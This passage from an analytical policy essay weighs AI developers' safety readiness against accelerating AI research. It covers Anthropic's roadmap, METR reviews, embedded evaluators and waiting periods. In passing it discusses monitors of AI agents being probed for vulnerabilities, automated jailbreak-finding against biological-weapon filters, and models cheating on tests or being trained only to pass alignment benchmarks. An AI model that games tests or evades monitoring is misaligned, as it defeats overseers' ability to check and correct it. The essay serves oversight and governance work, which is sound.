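| Moonshot: assess a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
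| Publish policy proposals for the whole industry | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July |
| Check systematically that training and behaviour fit Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |
| Build an internal jailbreak-finding method that matches the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Done 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
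| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open; added 19 October |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open; added 19 October |
| Complete a strong majority of listed security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added 19 October |

Jailbreak-finding is the clearest success. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February and gave itself 316 days, but needed only 229, or 72% of the time. Its system competed with the best human submissions on eight questions against three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. It won 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other. (The original goal covered chemical weapons too, but the results that Anthropic describes are only for biological ones.)

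Nobody knows how long the project would have taken at the old pace, so dividing 316 by 229 to get 1.4 doesn't give a reliable speed-up for safety work. The 316-day figure was a deadline, which may have included slack, and Anthropic already expected to use a lot of automation when it set it. The one direct comparison is between the finished system, which needed 24 to 48 hours, and the bounties, which took weeks to months. Even two weeks against 48 hours is a sevenfold speed-up, but only in finding jailbreaks, and building the system still took most of a year.

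The extreme-security assessment, by contrast, finished late, taking 181 days instead of the planned 43, or 4.2 times as long. Both projects count as completed, so a completion rate would not show this difference. To estimate W, we need time taken divided by time planned, which ranges here from 0.72 to 4.2.

### The roadmap against the threshold

In February, Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. Its declaration of 10 November 2026 therefore came several weeks before the earliest date it had planned for. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although according to Zinner, most relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against this.

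With those two dates, each goal has a margin in days. For the open goals, the table assumes that Anthropic finishes exactly on target.

| Goal | Date ready | Margin if crossed on 10 November | Margin if crossed on 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry policy proposals | 8 July 2026 | +125 | +7 |
| Moonshot security projects | 30 September 2026 | +41 | −77 |
| Jailbreak-finding | 6 October 2026 | +35 | −83 |
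| Embedded evaluator proposal | 15 December 2026 | −35 | −153 |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | −52 | −170 |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | −52 | −170 |
| Framework on pace | 15 January 2027 | −66 | −184 |
| Security improvements | 1 July 2027 | −233 | −351 |

The alignment goal has no row because Anthropic retired it without setting a new date. A scorer would have to record its margin as unknown, which is worse for planning than any of the negative numbers.

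These margins may be too harsh. Anthropic met the threshold based on models it hasn't built yet, so some of the danger these safeguards address may still be months away. But "eyes on everything" is meant to catch sabotage and theft during AI development, and Anthropic's models are already doing much of that development. The margin of −52 days for "eyes on everything" is therefore probably the most important one in the table.

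### What depends on the goals

Anthropic lists five measures of its own next to the threshold: the moonshot security projects, "eyes on everything", systematic alignment assessments, the jailbreak-finding method, and externally reviewed risk reports that describe progress on the other four. The policy calls roadmap goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals". If Anthropic misses one, it has to discuss the failure in a risk report. It also says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

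The firmest consequence of the threshold is outside review. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November the company declared the threshold met, but it didn't say that any existing model had crossed it. On a literal reading, then, no existing model makes the review compulsory. Anthropic could easily remove the doubt by treating its next report as covered by the requirement.

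Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the roadmap mostly as a list of things Anthropic already wanted to do, and doesn't expect it to bind the company in any important way. In his view, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

The goals partly support this criticism. Anthropic wants them to be ambitious but achievable, and it was "highly confident" of finishing the data retention report and choosing its moonshot projects on time. Those goals required a document and a decision, neither of which protects anything by itself. A company that sets enough goals like these can have an excellent record while its margins get worse. The jailbreak-finding goal was harder because Anthropic had to beat competitors to meet it, and it was only moderately confident that it would.

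Self-set goals still have some value as forecasts. Anthropic knows its staff and systems better than any outsider, and it had reason to choose dates that its own teams would take seriously. But it also chose which work to schedule. A readiness schedule should instead start from a dangerous capability and work back through every safeguard it requires, including those the developer doesn't know how to build. For each safeguard, the developer could publish a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance of finishing by 1 January. After a few years, outsiders could check whether about 70% of the safeguards given a 70% chance were finished on time.

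### Working through the margin

The readiness margin is D/a − W/s. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away at the old pace (D = 12) and the safeguard against it needs nine months of work at that pace (W = 9). These two numbers and the values of s are invented, but the values of a above 1 come from METR's estimate.

| Speed-up in safeguard work (s) | a = 1 | a = 1.3 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
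| 1 (no speed-up) | +3.0 | +0.2 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| 1.5 | +6.0 | +3.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | +7.5 | +4.7 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

At the old pace, the safeguard is ready three months early. If only capabilities speed up, almost all of that slack is gone at a factor of 1.3, which is METR's low figure. At METR's central figure the safeguard is three months late. The two dates coincide when

a = s × D/W,

which is 1.33 if safeguard work hasn't sped up at all and 2 if it has sped up by half. So a developer with these numbers could be in trouble long before it reached a twofold threshold, or could reach the threshold and still be exactly on time.

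D has to be the distance at the old pace, or the acceleration will be counted twice. If a forecaster extrapolates from the last few months of progress and estimates that the capability is six months away, that estimate already includes the acceleration and should replace D/a directly. Dividing it by two would give three months and make the margin look three months worse than it is.

The table also assumes that a stays constant. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. If the factor is two today and rises steadily to three over six months, a capability that would take six months at a constant factor of two arrives in about five, and a safeguard timed for month six is a month late. The error is larger for longer forecasts. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation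 leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case a constant factor would be badly misleading for anything due in 2028.

A developer can also use the formula to decide when to start. With s at 1 and a at 2, work on a nine-month safeguard has to begin when the capability is 18 months away at the old pace, not nine. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of its measures, and the need for a longer lead time is a good reason to add them.

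### Safeguards with a legal date

For a safeguard that starts on a date set by law, W/s becomes the number of months until that date, since AI research can't bring it forward. For example, the yearly outside audits in the Illinois law start on 1 January 2028, about 13 months from early December 2026.

| Acceleration factor | Old-pace progress before the audits start | Margin for a capability 12 months away at the old pace |
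|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 months | −1.0 |
| 1.3 | 17 months | −3.8 |
| 2 | 26 months | −7.0 |
| 3 | 39 months | −9.0 |

If AI progress doubles in speed, the models auditors face in 13 months will be 26 months ahead of today's at the old pace. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold in 13 months and about 117-fold in 26. Lawmakers who chose the date with ordinary progress in mind would have planned for the 11-fold increase.

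A legislature could reduce this problem by making a duty start on a fixed date or when a developer declares that it has met an acceleration threshold, whichever comes first. That would give developers a reason to delay the declaration, so the law would also need to let someone else make it.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The margin depends on four uncertain numbers, and a better estimate of one may help much more than a better estimate of another. To compare them, we can start from the case where the margin is zero (D = 12, a = 2, W = 9, s = 1.5) and change one input at a time. The range for a is METR's, and the range for W comes from applying the two ratios in Anthropic's record to a nine-month plan. The ranges for D and s are guesses because neither has a good record.

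| Input | Range | Resulting margin, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in safeguard work (s) | 1 to 2 | −3.0 to +1.5 |
| Distance to the capability (D) | 8 to 18 months | −2.0 to +3.0 |
| Acceleration factor (a) | 3 to 1.3 | −2.0 to +3.2 |
| Work left on the safeguard (W) | 38 to 6.5 months | −19.3 to +1.7 |

W affects the result by far the most, but its upper end comes from a single project that Anthropic chose to postpone, which makes 38 months an extreme case. Even so, a safeguard that took only twice as long as planned would be six months late. No value of a in METR's range would make it that late by itself. Public debate has focused on whether the acceleration factor is really two, while far fewer people have asked how long the unfinished safeguards will take or who is working on them.

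Changing one input at a time can overstate the effect of a, because the same AI tools may speed up both capabilities research and safety research. If a turns out to be three, s may also be higher than expected. The ratio s/a then matters more than a alone, so comparing safety and capabilities teams, as Chan and colleagues propose, would help more than estimating a more precisely.

Legal safeguards are the exception because once a law has a start date, W and s drop out of the calculation and only D and a remain uncertain. If a law starts in 13 months, an acceleration factor of 3 rather than 1.3 means 22 more months of old-pace progress before it takes effect. A precise acceleration factor is therefore more useful to a legislator choosing a start date than to the manager of a security project.

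## Checking readiness from outside

The developer supplies most of the numbers in a readiness margin. Outsiders can't normally see how many people are working on an unfinished safeguard, whether a filter is switched on, or how an unreleased model performs. How much they can check depends on their access, which falls roughly into four grades.

### Four grades of access

Public documents are the lowest grade of evidence, but they are good enough for some indicators. Laws, deadlines and archived goals are public, and anyone can test a released model. Companies are also easier to compare fairly when the evidence on each is of the same kind, as when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks. Public documents are much weaker evidence on alignment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level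 and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove.

A reviewer at the next grade reads an unredacted report, sometimes with supporting material, and can find errors that the public can't. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's February finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found one miscounted answer, which in a sample of 16 shifts the result by about six percentage points.

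Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to staff directly.

A legally required audit, such as the one Illinois will introduce in 2028, may involve less access than that, but the developer can't refuse it.

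| Grade of access | Readiness indicators it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Legal powers in force, goals met or missed by their published dates, cheating rates of released models | Whether safeguards are running, how unreleased models behave, how many incidents the developer kept private |
| Unredacted report | Whether a safety case supports its conclusion, what exceptions a security claim has, whether the public and private versions agree | Whether the evidence behind the report is accurate and complete |
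| Embedded evaluators | Time to detection, share of staged incidents caught, progress and staffing of safeguards, acceleration factor | Security against a state attacker, alignment beyond what the best tests detect, anything the developer declines to show |
| Legally required audit | Compliance with written rules on security controls, logs and incident reports, including records the developer would prefer to withhold | Anything the law leaves out or has no standard for, which at present includes most of alignment |

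Even an outsider with complete access couldn't establish that a model is aligned, because the developer doesn't know either. The grades of access also aren't strictly ranked. An auditor who visits once a year can miss a filter that was off for eleven months, while an embedded evaluator might notice it in the first week. A scorer should therefore publish the grade of access next to each reading, so that readers can distinguish "complete, according to public documents" from "complete, according to an embedded evaluator".

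### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the second grade can add to the first. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

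METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Suppose the true factor is equally likely to be above or below 1.97, and the uncertainty is about as wide as the range of 1.5 to 2.8 that METR later calculated from benchmark scores. The chance that the factor exceeds two is then about 46%. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was a little too high. If the midpoint should have been 1.9, the chance is still a bit under 40%. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the probability that the company had already crossed the threshold, which is what a reader would most want to know.

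METR published its review of this part of the report on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which is the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's policy. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But if the models crossed the threshold in July, every margin calculated from Anthropic's November declaration would shrink by almost four months.

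An unredacted report was enough to find the difference in wording and calculate the 1.97, but METR needed more to judge whether the acceleration was real. Anthropic gave it internal data for that assessment, including forecasts for a future model and the date each model became available to most employees. The dates were among the most useful items, and they let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

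Even with this access, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR was checking Anthropic's analysis of Anthropic's measurements, which can expose a bad inference but probably not an incorrect benchmark score.

The check was also slow. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed the "not yet twice as fast" claim on 14 August, and METR's correction came 83 days later. If progress had doubled in pace, that delay would equal about five and a half months of progress at the old pace. A developer that reports on a threshold should publish its own probability of having crossed it, which would have avoided most of the delay in this case. Any reviewer with the private report could confirm that number in an afternoon.

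### Who could redact what

The terms of METR's access to Anthropic have varied a good deal within a few months.

| Work, 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | What METR could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary | That Anthropic had this right |
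| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing | That Anthropic had these rights and made no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment and automated-research review, 5 November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
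| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; can require redactions in preset categories | Whether it considers a redaction justified |

In November, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important items it could and couldn't discuss, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

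Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That is an important loss for anyone calculating a readiness margin, because bottlenecks are one of the main reasons the acceleration factor might stop rising.

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because without it, readers couldn't distinguish a conclusion supported by hidden evidence from one with hardly any support. They still can't test the conclusion. Cotra read only the public version and judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but she relied partly on colleagues who had seen evidence she hadn't.

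### Whether the reason for secrecy covers safety evidence

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. This is a reasonable argument for redacting evidence about speed, and it is partly about safety. If Anthropic published what had made its training faster, competitors could copy it and would reach dangerous capabilities sooner too.

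The argument is much weaker for evidence about safeguards. The margin is D/a − W/s. A leaked training method raises a competitor's a, which shrinks its margin, while a published account of how to monitor agents lowers the competitor's W or raises its s, which widens the margin. Anthropic might lose a commercial advantage in both cases, but only the leak makes anyone less safe.

Cotra also argues that private exchanges between competing companies are socially and legally difficult, so their researchers learn mostly from each other's papers, system cards and risk reports. These usually lack the detail needed to copy a method of alignment training or monitoring. On her account, when companies keep safety evidence secret for competitive reasons, they withhold it from other developers who need it.

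The record suggests that companies can publish most of this information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, beyond the exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If four direct competitors could agree to that, commercial secrecy isn't a strong reason to withhold an incident's detection time or the share of staged attacks that a monitor caught.

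Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some safety evidence. A list of ways to evade a monitor would help attackers, and might help a misaligned model that read it. Some evidence also reveals how a developer trains its models. For example, a chart of cheating rates at each stage of training would show competitors what the stages are. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, four of the five redactions were there to protect intellectual property. METR judges such redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality.

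Often a developer could remove the sensitive part of the evidence and publish the rest. For example, it could publish the percentage of its computing power that goes to safety work, but not the total. Redactions could also expire, since a training secret loses its value as competitors catch up. Faster progress presumably makes that happen sooner. If neither approach would work, someone with authority could read the evidence in private. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get the full report to legislators without giving it to OpenAI.

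### Embedded evaluators since September

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. An outsider who sees only finished models can't tell whether a company has slowed down, and Amodei considers employee-like access the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable.

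Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators station supervisors inside some of the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand records and order changes, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges thinks something has gone badly wrong if Amodei believes METR could check Anthropic in that way. Gyges seems right about METR's powers, but the arrangement may still be useful, since an observer with no power to intervene can confirm whether a safeguard exists.

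Anthropic has moved fairly quickly. On 18 September it named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

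Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Anthropic can still redact some categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides what belongs in each category. A broad reading of "model architectures" might cover much of what Anthropic withheld in November, so the new terms could change less than they appear to.

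Six people is also a small team. The acceleration assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about 11 weeks to answer one main question. If each of five readiness indicators took as much work, six people would need around 23 weeks for one round. At an acceleration factor of two, an accepted safety case would last three months under the expiry rule suggested earlier, so the first results would lapse before the round was over. Later rounds should go faster because the team would already know the company, but a developer that wanted current readings on all five indicators would need a larger team.

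Other developers have made less specific promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a developer could do without embedding anyone. At the end of November, Amodei proposed putting both audits and embedded evaluators into law. Anthropic's roadmap proposal on government support for evaluators, due on 15 December, is meant to cover their funding, access and independence.

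### When the developer chooses the reviewer

Anthropic invited all of its current evaluators. This can bias the results even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose five qualified reviewers would accept a flawed safety case 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60% of the time. With a randomly chosen reviewer, the case has a 26% chance of passing. If the developer knows the reviewers' habits and picks the most lenient, the chance rises to 60%.

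Accenture and METR show how hard it is to find a reviewer with no ties to AI companies. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. METR runs on donations, but it has the social ties that Gyges criticises and uses access and computing credits that AI companies supply.

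The obvious remedy is for a regulator or an industry pool to assign reviewers from an approved list. This would take time, because each new reviewer has to learn how the company works and earn the trust of its security staff. There may also be too few qualified reviewers for the list to help much. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing. If only two organisations qualify, choosing between them at random would make little difference. For now, the best option may be to use two reviewers with different ties, such as Accenture and METR, and publish both results, though this would cost roughly twice as much.

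Publishing the evidence is an easier remedy where possible. Cotra argues that when evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can see who did a thorough job, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. The developer gives up some secrecy, and the evaluator needs time to write everything up.

### When the developer can withdraw money or access

An evaluator that could lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says that money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. A levy on all frontier developers would solve the funding problem, but it would require a law and someone to divide up the money. METR is less exposed to financial pressure than most evaluators because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, though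 donors can also withdraw their support.

Money wouldn't protect an evaluator's access, but a threshold could include a rule that discourages developers from withdrawing it. Whenever an evaluator lost access, every reading it had confirmed would count only as the developer's own claim until a replacement had checked it. This rule would sometimes be unfair, for instance to a company that had removed an evaluator for leaking, but a short grace period for finding a replacement would limit the damage.

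Guaranteed access also creates a security problem, because thieves could steal anything an evaluator can see from the evaluator's own systems. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

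Any assessment of the developer's security level should therefore treat an evaluator with employee-like access as an insider. Giving evaluators company laptops helps, since sensitive files can stay on the developer's systems. But the developer also keeps control of the evidence and could cut off access to it in the middle of an investigation. An agreement for an outside body to hold a sealed copy of the key records would reduce that risk, but that copy could also be stolen.

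### When developers tune the indicators

A readiness indicator becomes less informative once a developer's plans depend on it. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer can also improve its results on other indicators without changing the model. It could schedule a penetration test just after a big round of software updates, set the coverage date of a risk report just before a troublesome model arrives, or define a serious incident so narrowly that it hardly ever has one.

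For benchmarks, the evaluator can keep a second, private test of the same behaviour. If a model cheats in 2% of runs on the public test and 9% on an equally difficult private one, the gap is a rough measure of the tuning, and the threshold should use the 9%. Private tests take more work because somebody has to keep writing new ones. They also make results harder for others to reproduce, a problem Solaiman raises about current evaluation methods in general. She adds that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, and that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effects of the software around it.

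The best remedy is to take the choice of test dates and incident definitions away from the developer. The evaluator could pick the day of the test at random and classify the incidents itself from the raw logs, which requires embedded access. Surprise tests would interrupt the developer's work and might set off a real emergency response, so a few senior staff would need to know about them in advance.

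Developers can prepare for a fixed test more easily than for a direct attack on their safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The exercises took three and six person-weeks, which is little labour compared with most of the work in this section. But each exercise covers one system at one time, and a developer that fixes only the vulnerabilities on the list will look better the next time the same people try the same attacks. New testers would make that less likely, but would also make the comparison with the previous result less exact.

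## Deciding what to do when readiness lags

When the readiness margin, D/a − W/s, is negative, a developer can either finish the safeguard sooner or delay the capability. In late 2026, developers and their critics were discussing five ways to do one or the other.

| Response | Effect on the margin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More safety staff or computing power | Raises s, so the safeguard is ready sooner | Can't speed up a step with a fixed date, such as a new law |
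| Delayed training run | Postpones one model | Research continues, so the run starts later but with better methods |
| Waiting period | Lowers a, because researchers have to use an older model | The older model may be only slightly worse |
| Limit on research computing | Lowers a, because researchers run fewer experiments | Somebody has to decide which research counts |
| Halt | Brings a down to zero while it lasts | Competitors may carry on |

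Extra staff work on the safeguard directly. Slowing the capability only buys time, and somebody still has to spend that time on the safeguard.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic announced several of these responses together on 30 November. It had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Even six weeks of work by 100 people would add about 12 person-years to those areas. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues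 in its internal systems. Without a breakdown by severity, it is hard to tell how much safer the fixes made those systems.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. The company also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and paused general release of new ones until its misuse filters improved. The pause on releases comes closest to a readiness trigger, because it makes release depend on one safeguard. To make it a threshold, Anthropic would also have to state how well the filters must perform.

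The training delay is much less like a trigger. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Outsiders can't predict from this when the delay will end. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns to Fortune (2026) in September, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

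### What Amodei proposes for law

Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. An agency could extend this period substantially. He also wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is a relative threshold, but "corresponding" doesn't specify how much safety and security must improve for a given gain in capability, which a readiness margin is meant to define.

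In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had earlier wanted the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei's version of the blocking power would also cover training and internal use, which matter more when the danger comes from AI research inside the company. He wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials don't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

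### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, models how using AI in research speeds up the arrival of better AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the project's modelling to estimate what Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposal would achieve. The median estimate is that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

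Waiting periods do better. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest takeoff model separately and measured how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
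| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly measure the delay to different events. Each new model arrives a little later and then has to wait before it can help develop the next one, so the delay grows with each model. With a 14-day wait, each day of waiting adds about one day of delay by the time AI can automate research, two by the time it can do nearly all white-collar work, and 2.6 by the time of superintelligence.

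The longer the wait, the less each day of it delays superintelligence. With a 60-day wait, each day adds 2.1 days of delay. The effect per day presumably falls because a longer wait slows progress, so a 60-day-old model is less outdated than it would otherwise have been. Gould and Bostock similarly attribute the modest totals to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

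The training delay gains so little because other research continues. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and ways to use data, and the postponed run benefits from all of them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this build-up of unused progress a software overhang. It can lead to a sudden jump when training resumes, and thieves can steal the unused methods in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will recover "some (but far from all)" of the six weeks, while the modelled figure implies more than 90%. Both could be right if the next model is about six weeks late but the dangerous capabilities come from one of its successors.

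These figures are medians from wide distributions, and all depend on one project's account of how AI research speeds up. Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he considers generous. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly" more capable models, so a developer could perhaps avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements to its researchers, none of them significant alone. A law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the most capable one that has already completed the wait.

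### Whether the delays are long enough

At METR's central estimate of acceleration, the hypothetical safeguard in the earlier margin calculation was three months late. A 14-day wait doesn't gain three months by any of the milestones. A 60-day wait gains that much by superintelligence, but only about two months by full research automation. The safeguards that matter most here, such as monitoring of AI research, are needed before research is fully automated, when waiting periods have gained the least time.

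Anthropic's real schedule has larger gaps. Its target date for a strong majority of its listed security improvements is 233 days after it declared the acceleration threshold met. Even the 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's result would cover only a little over half of that gap, and the delay builds up gradually, so a capability due next spring would get only a small part of it.

Speeding up safety work may therefore help more than a short wait. In the same hypothetical case, raising s from 1 to 1.5 removes the three-month shortfall. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed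 to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by less than one percentage point.

In that model, nearly all of the benefit comes from doing more safety research rather than from slowing capabilities. But the model assumes that computing power reliably produces knowledge about safety. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks many years of slowdown are needed. If he is right, reassigning 100 employees will help with security and monitoring but leave the hardest part of W almost unchanged.

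### The objection to using readiness as the trigger

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against making the pace of development depend on safety arguments. The AI Futures Project published the piece on the same day as Amodei's essay. Under the system he criticises, a company can deploy a model only after arguing convincingly that it will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

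Westover's first complaint is that deploying a dangerous model is only one source of risk. A company with poor security could have its research methods stolen before it has even built a dangerous model. Waiting for a model to fail its review may also leave too little time to slow down. Competitors and other countries will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing now shows them that the company is serious. Westover adds that the system would discourage developers from running their models on tasks where the models might misbehave, so people would know less about what the models can do.

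He also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. He expects safetywashing, in which companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give this some support. METR found one of the company's arguments inadequate and questioned the method of another, but agreed both times that the risk was low, and development continued.

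Westover thinks developers should slow down before a science of risk assessment exists, though he isn't against risk assessment and concedes that his opponents' system might also err by pausing for too long. As a stopgap, he suggests that companies could use only models at least six months old, or only models from before February 2026, for AI research. He also suggests that the law could instead cap spending on research computing at between zero and 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Governments would then try to agree on an international ban until they knew how to build powerful AI safely.

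### Limits on research computing

Larsen and Dean propose the most detailed version of a computing limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A company would log every job on its AI chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's computing power before the limit. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of runaway progress, by a year.

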